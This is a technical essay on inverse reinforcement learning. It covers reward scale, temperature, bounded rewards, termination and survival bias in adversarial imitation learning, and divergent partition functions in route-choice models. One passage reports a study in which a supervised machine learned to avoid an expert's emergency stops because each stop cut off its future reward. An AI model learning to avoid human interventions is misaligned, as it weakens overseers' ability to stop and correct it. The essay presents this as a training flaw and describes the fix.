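# Reward scale, temperature and bounded reward in exponentiated-return models of human demonstrators

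## How these models turn reward into a probability of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to work out what someone wants, expressed as a reward function that scores each step of behaviour, from a record of what they do. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the machine-learning version to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, and note that economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

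The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the analyst observes, is in some state s (a street corner, say) and takes an action a (turning left). The world then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are called the dynamics, which are deterministic if every action has exactly one possible outcome. A complete sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written τ. Each step earns a reward r(s,a), and the return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the formulas below omit.

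Recovering r from behaviour is hard because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any record of behaviour. People are also too inconsistent to be optimal for any interesting reward. Suppose a person walks home from work by a short route on three days in four and by a long route on the other. If the walker always maximises return, both routes must be optimal, so they must have exactly the same return. Equal returns are implausible for someone who prefers the short route, and they don't explain why the split is three to one.

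Exponentiated-return models get around this by letting behaviour be random in a particular way. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R(τ)/α), where α is a positive number called the temperature. For the walker this means

P(short) / P(long) = exp((R_short − R_long)/α) = 3,

and taking logarithms gives (R_short − R_long)/α = ln 3 = 1.10. The left-hand side is the reward gap divided by the temperature; the right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. If α is 1, the short way is better by 1.10 units of reward. A higher α makes behaviour more random for the same rewards, and as α approaches zero the walker takes the better route every time.

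### The optimality variable

Why an exponential? One derivation, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out in full, treats the matter as a problem in conditional probability. Attach to each step t a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, the optimality variable, and stipulate that

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/α).

(Rewards had better not be positive here, or the "probability" exceeds one.) Now suppose that every step was optimal, and ask which trajectories are likely given that supposition. By Bayes' rule the answer is proportional to the probability of the trajectory multiplied by the probability of a "yes" at every step:

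p(τ | all Oₜ = 1) ∝ p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/α)

= [ p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] · exp(R(τ)/α).

The second line follows because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the step rewards add up to the return. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the square bracket equals one for every possible trajectory and zero for the rest. Each possible trajectory then has probability exp(R(τ)/α), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

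For the walker, suppose α = 1 and the rewards are −1 for the short way and −2.10 for the long way. The probability that the optimality variable is "yes" is then 0.368 for the short way and 0.122 for the long way. If both ways were equally likely beforehand, conditioning on "yes" gives the short way a probability of 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.122) = 0.75, as expected.

The 0.368 is not the chance that the walker takes the short way. Nobody observes the optimality variables; the analyst sets them all to "yes". Levine concedes that the definition may look "peculiar and arbitrary" but defends it because it produces a tidy distribution. The derivation therefore shows that the exponential formula is legitimate probability theory, but it gives no reason to think that human choices follow it.

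The full derivation also includes a prior probability for each action, before any conditioning. Levine takes this prior to be uniform and drops it as a constant, which is harmless as long as every state offers the same number of actions. Street corners differ in how many actions they offer, so the dropped prior matters below.

### Three versions of the model

Because the walker makes only one choice and faces no chance events, every version of the model gives the same answer. With several junctions on the way home, there are at least three versions to distinguish.

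The oldest of those that go by the name "maximum entropy" assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached it without optimality variables. They described each driving route by counts of its features, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns, and required the model to reproduce the drivers' average counts. Many probability distributions over routes do that. Ziebart and colleagues picked the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, on the grounds that any other would build in preferences that the data do not call for. The solution is

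P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where the return is a weighted sum of the features and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. Here the temperature is fixed at 1.

The second version works one action at a time. Let Q∗(s,a) be the return from taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. A "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrator chooses with probability

P(a|s) = exp(Q∗(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q∗(s,a′)/α),

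where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s. This way of turning a list of values into probabilities is called a softmax. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL of 2007 uses this version, and Rawat and Rust observe that it treats randomness as a failure to optimise. There is something odd about the demonstrator it describes, who may well slip at this junction but who values every option as if they will never slip again.

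Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which the two versions assign different probabilities to three paths from A to B with equal returns. Paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then fork, while path 3 is separate from the start. The trajectory version gives each path a probability of one third because their returns are equal. In the Boltzmann-rational version, the traveller at A has two actions of equal value and takes each half the time, and those on the shared stretch split evenly again at the fork. Path 3 therefore gets 50 per cent and paths 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. The optimality-variable derivation gives the same figures if it keeps a uniform prior over the actions available at each junction, because that prior already assigns the paths 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Ziebart and colleagues consider it a defect that a path loses probability merely because other paths branch off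 it. They call the effect "label bias", a term from work on labelling sequences.

Whether it is a defect depends on how people really choose, but the choice of version changes the inferred reward. Suppose travellers use the three paths equally often. The inferred rewards are then equal under the trajectory version. But two thirds of travellers choose the shared stretch over path 3, a ratio of two to one, so under the Boltzmann-rational version paths 1 and 2 are each inferred to be better than path 3 by α ln 2, or 0.69α. If half the travellers instead took path 3 and a quarter took each of the others, the inferred rewards would be equal under the Boltzmann-rational version, and path 3 would be better by 0.69α under the trajectory version.

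Ziebart and colleagues compared the trajectory model with the Boltzmann-rational model on twelve weeks of data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the trajectory model's predicted routes overlapped with 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, against 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational model. The average log probability of the real routes was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under the other. These advantages are modest, and the second may be partly an artefact, because the trajectory model could spread its probability over a restricted class of reasonably good routes. The experiment tests only prediction, and it cannot show which model better recovers the drivers' true rewards because those were unknown.

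The third version is the causal-entropy model, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced in 2010 for settings where information arrives step by step. The demonstrator maximises expected return plus α times the entropy of their own action choices, added up over the steps. "Causal" has a narrow meaning here, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) puts plainly: each action may depend on past states but not on future ones. The solution is again a softmax, but over different values, which satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

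Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

The E in the first line is the average over random outcomes. An optimal demonstrator would value a state at the maximum of its Q-values. The second line is called "soft" because it replaces that maximum with a smoothed one, the logarithm of the summed exponentials. The smoothed maximum is always at least as high as the maximum, and with n equally good options it is higher by α ln n.

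That excess corrects the three-path example. Let each path have return R. The fork offers two equally good continuations, so the shared stretch is worth R + α ln 2, while path 3 is worth R. Under the softmax, travellers at A therefore choose the shared stretch with odds of two to one and divide evenly at the fork, so each path gets one third. Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the causal-entropy model matches the trajectory version whenever the dynamics are deterministic. In that case the log-probability of each action is (r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))/α. When these are summed along a trajectory, every intermediate V cancels, leaving (R(τ) − V(s₁))/α. The trajectory's probability is therefore exp(R(τ)/α)/Z, with Z = exp(V(s₁)/α).

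When outcomes are uncertain, the trajectory formula and the causal-entropy model assign different probabilities to behaviour. The trajectory formula lets a high return make up for the low probability of a lucky outcome, so it favours risky behaviour, whereas the causal-entropy model lets the demonstrator choose only actions.

Papers use these terms and symbols inconsistently. "Maximum entropy IRL" means the whole-trajectory formula in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) and a likelihood over single actions in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) starts from a demonstrator who maximises reward plus entropy, but then uses the trajectory formula multiplied by the probabilities of chance events, which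 is exact only when nothing is random. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) divides Q∗ by λ and calls λ an "inverse temperature", but λ is a temperature, because behaviour becomes more random as it grows. A true inverse temperature, β = 1/α, where α is the temperature, multiplies the values, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor.

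### Noise in the values

Economists derive the same softmax from the random-utility model. Each option has a value v that the analyst can model, plus a shock that the walker can see and the analyst cannot, such as rain or a parcel to collect. The walker does not randomise, and takes whichever option has the higher total that day. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax.

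The proof is short. Take shocks of scale 1, so that option i's total falls below x with probability exp(−exp(vᵢ − x)), and write S for the sum of exp(vᵢ) over all options. The probability that option k comes out on top is the chance that its total lands at x while all the others fall below x, added up over every x:

∫ exp(vₖ − x) · exp(−S · exp(−x)) dx.

Substituting u = exp(−x) turns this into exp(vₖ) · ∫ exp(−S·u) du, with u running from zero to infinity, which equals exp(vₖ)/S. With shocks of scale α, the same steps give exp(vₖ/α) divided by the corresponding sum, so the temperature here is the scale of the shocks that the analyst does not observe. For the walker, the shocks favour the long way by more than 1.10α on one day in four.

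The argument for a softmax depends on the shocks having a Gumbel distribution, so noise in people's choices is not by itself a reason to expect one. Normally distributed shocks, for instance, give different probabilities with no such closed formula. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) restates a converse due to the economist Daniel McFadden, which says that, under fairly mild conditions, independent and identically distributed shocks that produce softmax choices must be Gumbel.

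In a problem with several steps, the random-utility model matches the causal-entropy version, not the Boltzmann-rational one. In the three-path example, a traveller who heads for the fork will see fresh shocks there and take the better of two options. If the shocks average zero, the expected gain from this choice is α ln 2, which is also the amount that the soft Bellman equations add. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the equivalence in general for mean-zero shocks whose scale equals the weight on entropy, and concludes that the two models cannot be distinguished from any record of states and actions.

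The two readings explain the walker's behaviour very differently. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that, on the random-utility reading, the demonstrator behaves optimally once the shocks are taken into account. The long way was therefore the better way on the fourth day. On the entropy reading, the walker either likes variety for its own sake or makes mistakes at a steady rate. Rawat and Rust find the first explanation hard to motivate, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. An analyst can predict tomorrow's route without knowing which explanation is right, but needs to know in order to help the walker get what they want, because the answer determines whether the choice on the fourth day should be corrected.

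The figure of 1.10 therefore depends on several assumptions as well as the walker's record. The optimality variable requires an upper bound on reward, and the trajectory formula requires a finite Z. The temperature must be set before 1.10 can be read as an amount of reward. When outcomes are uncertain, the choice of version determines how the walker is assumed to treat chance. Every version attributes the walker's departures from the best route to the choice or to the value of the options, never to a false belief about which way is shorter.

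## Why reward needs an upper bound, and when subtracting the maximum changes behaviour

The optimality variable is either "yes" or "no", so its two probabilities must add up to one. If the probability of "yes" is exp(r/α), then

p(Oₜ = 0 | sₜ, aₜ) = 1 − exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)/α).

With α = 1, a reward of −1 gives 1 − 0.368 = 0.632, but a reward of +1 gives 1 − 2.718 = −1.718, which cannot be a probability. The definition therefore works only if no step has a positive reward.

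Levine offers two ways round this. The first is to subtract the largest possible reward from every step, so that the best step scores zero. He calls the negativity assumption "not actually very strong", since the subtraction turns any reward with an upper bound into an "exactly equivalent" one. The second is to treat exp(r/α) as an unnormalised factor, a weight that can be any positive number, instead of a probability. Dividing by Z then turns the weights into probabilities. The weight for "no" is irrelevant because the analyst only conditions on "yes". One can even delete the optimality variables and keep the weights.

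Both repairs have drawbacks. Take the walker from the previous section, with α = 1 and rewards of −1 for the short way home and −2.10 for the long way. Subtracting the maximum gives 0 and −1.10, so the probabilities of "yes" become 1 and 0.333. Suppose the model also covers weekends, when the walker can take a taxi with a reward of +2. Subtracting this new maximum changes the weekday rewards to −3 and −4.10, and the probabilities of "yes" fall to 0.050 and 0.017. The short way is still three times as likely as the long way, as it should be, but the short way's "probability of being optimal" has dropped from 1 to 0.05 because of an option that isn't available on a weekday. This number depends on the highest reward anywhere in the model, so it is not the chance that the walker did the right thing. The other repair, using the unnormalised factor, gives up the probability interpretation entirely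 and keeps only the ratios.

Dropping the highest attainable value, C, is harmless unless the model is conditioned on "no", meaning that the behaviour is not optimal. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, condition on "no" because they train a robot to avoid non-optimal behaviour as well as to approach optimal behaviour. They therefore need C, which they note is generally unknown. In the walker example, if the short way is the best option in the model, conditioning on "no" makes the walker take the long way with certainty. If the model also includes the taxi, the short and long ways are both almost certain to be non-optimal (0.950 and 0.983), and conditioning on "no" gives them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa remove C by multiplying their training objective by 1 − exp((V(s) − C)/α).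 This factor differs between states, so multiplying by it also changes how much each state counts.

The restriction requires reward to have an upper bound but not a lower one. A reward of minus infinity gives a step zero probability, which is a good way to model something the demonstrator would never do. A penalty that grows without limit, such as the squared distance from a target, is also allowed. A positive reward that grows without limit has no maximum to subtract, and the unnormalised factor can accommodate it only if Z stays finite.

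### When the subtraction cancels

Let c be the amount subtracted from each step and T(τ) the number of steps in trajectory τ. The new return is R(τ) − c·T(τ), so the odds between two trajectories become

P′(τ₁)/P′(τ₂) = P(τ₁)/P(τ₂) · exp(−c·(T(τ₁) − T(τ₂))/α).

If all trajectories have the same length, the last factor is one and the subtraction doesn't change behaviour. Levine's tutorial assumes a fixed number of steps, so the claim of exact equivalence is correct there. When lengths differ, the subtraction lowers a trajectory's return by c for each step, which favours shorter trajectories.

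The subtraction also cancels in one case where lengths vary. The discount factor γ, a number below one, can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues at each step, whatever the demonstrator does. With probability 1 − γ, the process ends and moves to an absorbing state with zero reward. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds discounting into its trajectory model this way and allows only one action in the absorbing state, so that no entropy accumulates there either.

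In the causal-entropy model, discounting changes the first soft Bellman equation to Q = r + γE[V(s′)]. Subtracting c from every reward then lowers every Q and every V by the same amount, k = c/(1 − γ). To check this, substitute the lowered values into the equation:

(r − c) + γ(E[V(s′)] − k) = Q − (c + γk) = Q − k,

because c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ). The smoothed maximum falls by k when all its inputs do, so Q − V stays the same, and so does the policy. Put differently, the expected number of steps is 1/(1 − γ) whatever the demonstrator does, so every policy pays the same expected fee.

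This proof relies on taking an ordinary average over chance outcomes, which the trajectory formula does not do. Suppose that α = 1 and that a second step follows the first with probability one half. Option A gives a reward of 0 and then 1, while option B gives 0.5 and then 0. In the causal-entropy model, both options are worth 0.5 before subtracting 1 from each step and −1 afterwards, so the demonstrator chooses evenly in both cases. The trajectory formula gives A a weight of ½·e⁰ + ½·e¹ = 1.859 and B a weight of e^0.5 = 1.649, so A has a probability of 53 per cent. After the subtraction, the weights are 0.368 and 0.415, and A's probability falls to 47 per cent. The subtraction makes one-step trajectories relatively more likely under the formula, which favours B because its reward comes in the first step.

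A constant shift in reward can disturb training even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that in a standard implementation of the learning algorithm PPO, the value and policy updates share one limit on their size. When the study gave the two updates separate networks and limits, and retuned some settings, the sign of the reward was no longer the main influence on performance. This is a problem with the learner, whereas the per-step penalty changes which behaviour is best.

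### A game the player may leave

People usually influence when an activity ends. Suppose a player can leave a game now, for a return of 0, or play two more steps at +1 each, for a return of 2. With α = 1, the probability of staying is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent.

The largest reward is +1, so Levine's first repair is to subtract 1. If the analyst subtracts it from the playing steps alone, both options return 0 and the probability of staying falls to 50 per cent. If the analyst also subtracts 1 from each of the two steps that a player who leaves now would spend outside, leaving returns −2, staying returns 0, and the probability of staying is again 88 per cent. The second calculation preserves the original probability because it makes the two trajectories equally long.

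But a player who leaves keeps receiving −1 per step after the first two steps. Over an endless horizon, both options therefore have a return of −∞. Staying first is still ahead by 2 when the rewards are compared step by step, but both exponentials are zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Discounting makes the returns finite. Leaving now then returns −1/(1 − γ) and staying for two steps first returns −γ²/(1 − γ), so staying is ahead by 1 + γ, the discounted value of two steps at +1.

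The theory of reward shaping leads to the same conclusion. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where the potential Φ is any function of the state, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A constant potential of c/(1 − γ) subtracts c from every step, so a constant shift is a special case of shaping. In tasks that end, however, the potential of the terminal state has to be zero, so the final step must subtract c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This larger amount is the discounted sum of c over the final step and all the steps that would have followed if the task had continued. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Grześ (2017) with showing that violating this condition changes the solution a learner converges to.

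The mistake also works in reverse, when the analyst starts from behaviour. Suppose the analyst sees players staying 88 per cent of the time, requires playing steps to have rewards of zero or less, and scores leaving as 0. Staying can then never return more than leaving, so the model cannot assign it more than 50 per cent. The best available fit is a reward of zero, from which the analyst would conclude that the players are indifferent to a game they plainly prefer to continue. (If each step offered several distinct moves, there would be more ways of staying and the probability could exceed one half, but that would reflect the number of moves.)

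### Survival bias and termination bias

Researchers ran into this problem in imitation learning, which trains a machine to copy a demonstrator. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator estimates D(s,a), the probability that a step came from the demonstrator rather than the imitator. The imitator learns to maximise a reward computed from D. One common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. As in the exponentiated-return model, the time after an episode ends counts as zero reward, although GAIL's rewards are not obtained by fitting that model to human choices.

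*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explained the consequences with a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An imitator could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping imitator's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the imitator's, so it gets D = 2/3. The move back to 1 never occurs in the demonstrations, so it gets D = 0.

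With the positive reward and natural logarithms, those three moves earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. At γ = 0.99 the expert's path returns 1.78 and the loop returns 2.44, so the imitator does better by going round again. The direct path would return more only if the first move earned less than about 2 per cent of what the final move earns, and it actually earns 63 per cent. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this preference for looping survival bias, and give a more general condition for it in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. If each expert action earns a fixed positive reward and every other action earns zero, looping forever is at least as good as finishing whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ². This holds when γ is about 0.618 or more, and practical values are close to 1.

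The opposite fault is termination bias. If every step has a negative reward and termination has a reward of zero, the imitator can increase its return by ending the episode early, and no value of D can give a bonus for staying alive. Rewards that can take either sign can also cause this bias. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the imitator from the expert, so most of the imitator's steps earn negative rewards and it learns to end the episode early.

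This kind of bias can look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator's output at D = 0.5 for every step, which gives a constant positive reward. They used it to train an imitator on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The imitator reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and outscored one that copied the expert's actions directly. On robot-arm tasks where the aim was to finish quickly, the same positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

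Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested several reward shapes on six simulated tasks, with five expert trajectories per task. A score of 1 is roughly the expert's level.

| Task | Can it end early? | −log(1 − D), never negative | log D, never positive | log D − log(1 − D), either sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.101 | 1.104 | 1.105 |
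| Reacher | No | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.101 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.007 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.069 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.966 | 0.020 | 0.324 |

When episodes have a fixed length, the sign of the reward makes almost no difference, as the algebra predicts. When falling over ends the episode, the never-positive reward fails every time. The three columns are functions of D that differ by more than a constant, so comparing them doesn't isolate the constant's effect. A positive sign is also not enough by itself, since another shape that Wang tried, with rewards between 1 and e, failed on Ant and did poorly on Walker2d.

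### Learning what the end is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues stopped assuming that the end of an episode is worth zero. They added an explicit absorbing state after the last step, marked it with an extra indicator, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it from both the expert's and the imitator's episodes. The final step then returns r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r_end/(1 − γ), where r_end is the learned reward. With r_end = −c, this supplies exactly the lump sum the shaping argument requires. Computing the sum directly was much less stable than letting the learner approach it recursively. With this change, the imitator learned the robot-arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning? (2021)*, a larger comparison, found that the positive reward did much better than the alternatives on variable-length tasks without an absorbing state, and that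 adding one removed this advantage.

A single learned reward for the end of an episode cannot fit both success and failure. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where an episode can end either way. In one task, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Kostrikov and colleagues' method, which gives every ending the same absorbing state, led to poor policies in these worlds, as did the never-positive reward. Jena and colleagues got better results from log D − log(1 − D), which penalises a step away from the expert's path as much as it rewards a step along it, so an agent gains nothing by looping. However, the same reward appears in the last column of Wang's table and fails on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, so changing the range of the rewards does not settle whether ending an episode is worth more than continuing it.

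Other researchers have removed variable episode endings. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did so because the rule for ending an episode reveals information about the task even to a learner that never sees the reward. The documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, includes the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, instead tests for the fault in isolation, using two three-state tasks, one with a reward of +1 everywhere and the other with −1. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well on the second and badly on the first.

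Recent work still runs into this problem. *RAPID* (2025), which teaches drones to fly from camera images, uses an IRL method that must handle absorbing states explicitly. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a machine and can press an emergency stop. When each stop ended the episode, the machine lost all later reward. This penalty was enough to teach it to avoid interventions even with the reward for interventions set to zero throughout, and its success rate collapsed. The fix was to treat a stop as a break in the recording, so that the estimated value of the next state still counts.

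Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, subtract the maximum reward in order to change the robot's behaviour. When success ends the episode, positive rewards give a robot an incentive to "stay alive" and never finish the task. The researchers therefore subtract the highest learned reward found in the demonstrations from every step and clip whatever is still positive, so that delay lowers the total reward. Their full method raised success on a threading task from 14 to 92 per cent, though that comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), the negative learned reward matched or beat a constant negative reward, especially when demonstrations were few. Where the two matched, a plain incentive to hurry did as well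 as the learned reward. This is sensible engineering for a robot that has to finish its job, but the incentive to hurry comes from the engineer and isn't evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

### What the zero point implies about values

A reward of +1 for each step of play and 0 for each step outside fits the behaviour of the player who stays 88 per cent of the time. Over any fixed number of steps, a reward of 0 for play and −1 for outside also fits. Under the first reward the game is good, while under the second the game is neutral and the rest of life is bad. We can infer from the player's choices only that a step of play is worth 1 more than a step outside.

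The sign of an inferred reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the reward the model assigns to stopping. Software that scores the end of an episode as zero sets that reward implicitly, and shifting only the other rewards then changes the comparison. If the analyst lowers the reward for each playing step to −0.5 and leaves the end at zero, the model predicts that the player stays only 27 per cent of the time. A machine that maximised this reward on the player's behalf would end the game at once. The same applies to a job, a course of treatment, a conversation or anything else a person can choose to continue.

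Learning a reward for ending an episode helps only if the data include enough information about ending, and data on people often don't. A log of play stops when the player leaves, so it doesn't show whether they went to dinner with friends or to an empty flat. To conclude that the player values the game, rather than just prefers it to the alternative, an analyst needs evidence of what the alternative is and how good or bad it is.

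## When the sum over possible behaviours is infinite

Keeping every reward at or below zero gives each step a valid probability of "yes", but Z, the sum of exp(return/α) over all trajectories, can still be infinite. The formula then gives every trajectory a probability of zero. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that Z can be infinite in problems with a zero-reward absorbing state and no time limit, even when every other state has a negative reward.

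A model with one state shows why. A walker stands at the gate of a park, where n different paths each lead once round the pond and back to the gate. A lap has a reward of −c on any of the paths, and going home has a reward of 0 and ends the walk. There are nᵏ ways to walk exactly k laps, each with a return of −kc, so

Z = Σ nᵏ · exp(−kc/α) = Σ xᵏ, where x = n · exp(−c/α),

and k runs from zero upwards. This is a geometric series. It adds up to 1/(1 − x) if x is below one, which means that c/α must exceed ln n, and otherwise it is infinite. Each extra lap makes any particular walk less likely, but it also multiplies the number of walks by n.

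With three paths and α = 1, Z is finite only if the penalty per lap exceeds ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the penalty is 2, the walker goes home with probability 0.59 on each visit to the gate and walks x/(1 − x), or about 0.7, laps on average. If it is 1.2, the average rises to about 9.4 laps. If it is 1, x is 1.104 and Z is infinite, even though every lap has negative reward and going home has zero reward. Subtracting the maximum reward doesn't help, because the maximum is already zero.

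The causal-entropy model fails at the same point. With z = exp(V/α), the soft Bellman equation for the gate is z = 1 + xz. At c = 1 its only solution is z = −9.65, which is impossible because exp(V/α) must be positive. A walker who chooses evenly among n paths gains α ln n in entropy per lap, and the values become infinite once this gain equals or exceeds the reward lost on the lap.

Raising the temperature can therefore make the sum infinite even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose each lap has a reward of −2. The walker averages 0.7 laps at α = 1 and about 80 at α = 1.8, and from α = 1.82 upwards the model has no solution. An analyst who raises α to describe a more careless walker, without changing the rewards, can end up with a model that makes no prediction.

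When the analyst works backwards from behaviour, there is some reassurance. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if every recorded trajectory ends after finitely many steps, the best-fitting rewards must make Z finite. As x approaches one, Z grows without limit and the probability of any recorded walk falls to zero, so the best fit stays away from the boundary. For a walker who averages m laps, it satisfies x/(1 − x) = m, which gives

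c = α ln(n(1 + m)/m).

With three paths and α = 1, the inferred penalty per lap is 1.79 for someone who averages one lap and 1.11 for someone who averages a hundred. The estimate stays above 1.10 for any record of finite walks, so the model implies that even a person who goes round the pond all afternoon dislikes every lap.

### From a park to a road network

Transport researchers know the problem from the recursive logit model, in which a traveller chooses a route one road link at a time. It is the causal-entropy model on a deterministic network, derived from Gumbel shocks. Let M be a matrix whose entry for places i and j is exp(v/α) if a link leads from i to j with reward v, and zero if none does. Let z be the list of values exp(V/α), and let b be one at the destination and zero elsewhere. The soft Bellman equations become

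z = Mz + b, so that z = b + Mb + M²b + M³b + …

The k-th power of M sums the weights of all routes with k links, so this series is Z with its terms grouped by route length. It converges if the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. For the park, M is the single number x.

Having infinitely many routes is not a problem in itself. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) gives an example of a small network with a cycle that travellers could repeat for ever, but routes with two or more cycles have a total probability of only 0.0009.

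In some networks, Z is infinite whatever the coefficients. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) describes one with a central place and two neighbours, each of which also leads to the destination. Moving to or from one neighbour has a reward of u, and moving to or from the other has a reward of −u, where u is a coefficient to be estimated. With α = 1, the two round trips have weights e²ᵘ and e⁻²ᵘ. Z is finite only if these add up to less than one, but their sum is always at least two. If the analyst subtracts 1 from the reward of every move between these places, the condition becomes e⁻²(e²ᵘ + e⁻²ᵘ) < 1, which admits values of u between about −0.99 and 0.99. The range of preferences that can be estimated from the data then depends on the amount the analyst chose to subtract.

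### A positive value that the search could not reach

Oyama (2023), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, tested what happens when travellers like something about a road. The standard estimator tries one set of coefficients after another and solves for z each time, so a single inadmissible set can end the run. Oyama compared it with a version that caps the number of steps in a trip and lets travellers enter a place only if they can still reach the destination in the steps remaining. Z then has finitely many terms, so it is finite for any coefficients.

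The simulations used the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case with 24 nodes and 76 links. The reward for a link was its length multiplied by (β_length + β_capacity × capacity), minus 10 for a U-turn, with capacity scaled so that the largest road has a value of 1. Oyama generated routes from the standard model and split them into ten samples of 2,400. When both true coefficients were negative (−2.0 for length and −1.5 for capacity), the standard and capped estimators gave estimates that matched to four decimal places. When the true values were −2.5 for length and +2.0 for capacity, the standard estimator failed on all ten samples. The capped estimator, with a limit of 15 steps, succeeded on all ten, and its estimates averaged −2.480 and 1.977.

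The true coefficients were admissible, since the standard model had generated the data. Oyama then pooled the samples and varied the starting point. The standard estimator reached the right answer from (−4, 3), but from (−1, −1) and (−3, 0) its search entered the inadmissible region and stopped. The capped estimator succeeded from all three, and also from three starting points inside the inadmissible region. The standard estimator's failures were therefore due to its search. Even the largest road had a net reward of −0.5 per unit of length, so the simulated travellers disliked driving on every road, though they disliked large roads less than small ones.

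The same qualification applies to Oyama's real data, 410 walks recorded by GPS in a square mile around Kannai station in Yokohama. Both estimators worked when the reward included only length and crosswalks. When Oyama added street greenery, the standard estimator failed from all 41 starting points tried, while the capped estimator found a positive value for greenery. Oyama then successfully estimated the standard model in a second phase, using the capped estimates as the starting point.

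| | Standard, no greenery | Capped, no greenery | Standard with greenery, two-phase | Capped with greenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, per 10 m | −0.297 | −0.245 | −0.318 | −0.266 |
| Crosswalk | −0.924 | −0.774 | −0.936 | −0.791 |
| Greenery, per 10 m | – | – | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| Log-likelihood | −1,773.0 | −1,637.5 | −1,743.8 | −1,612.9 |

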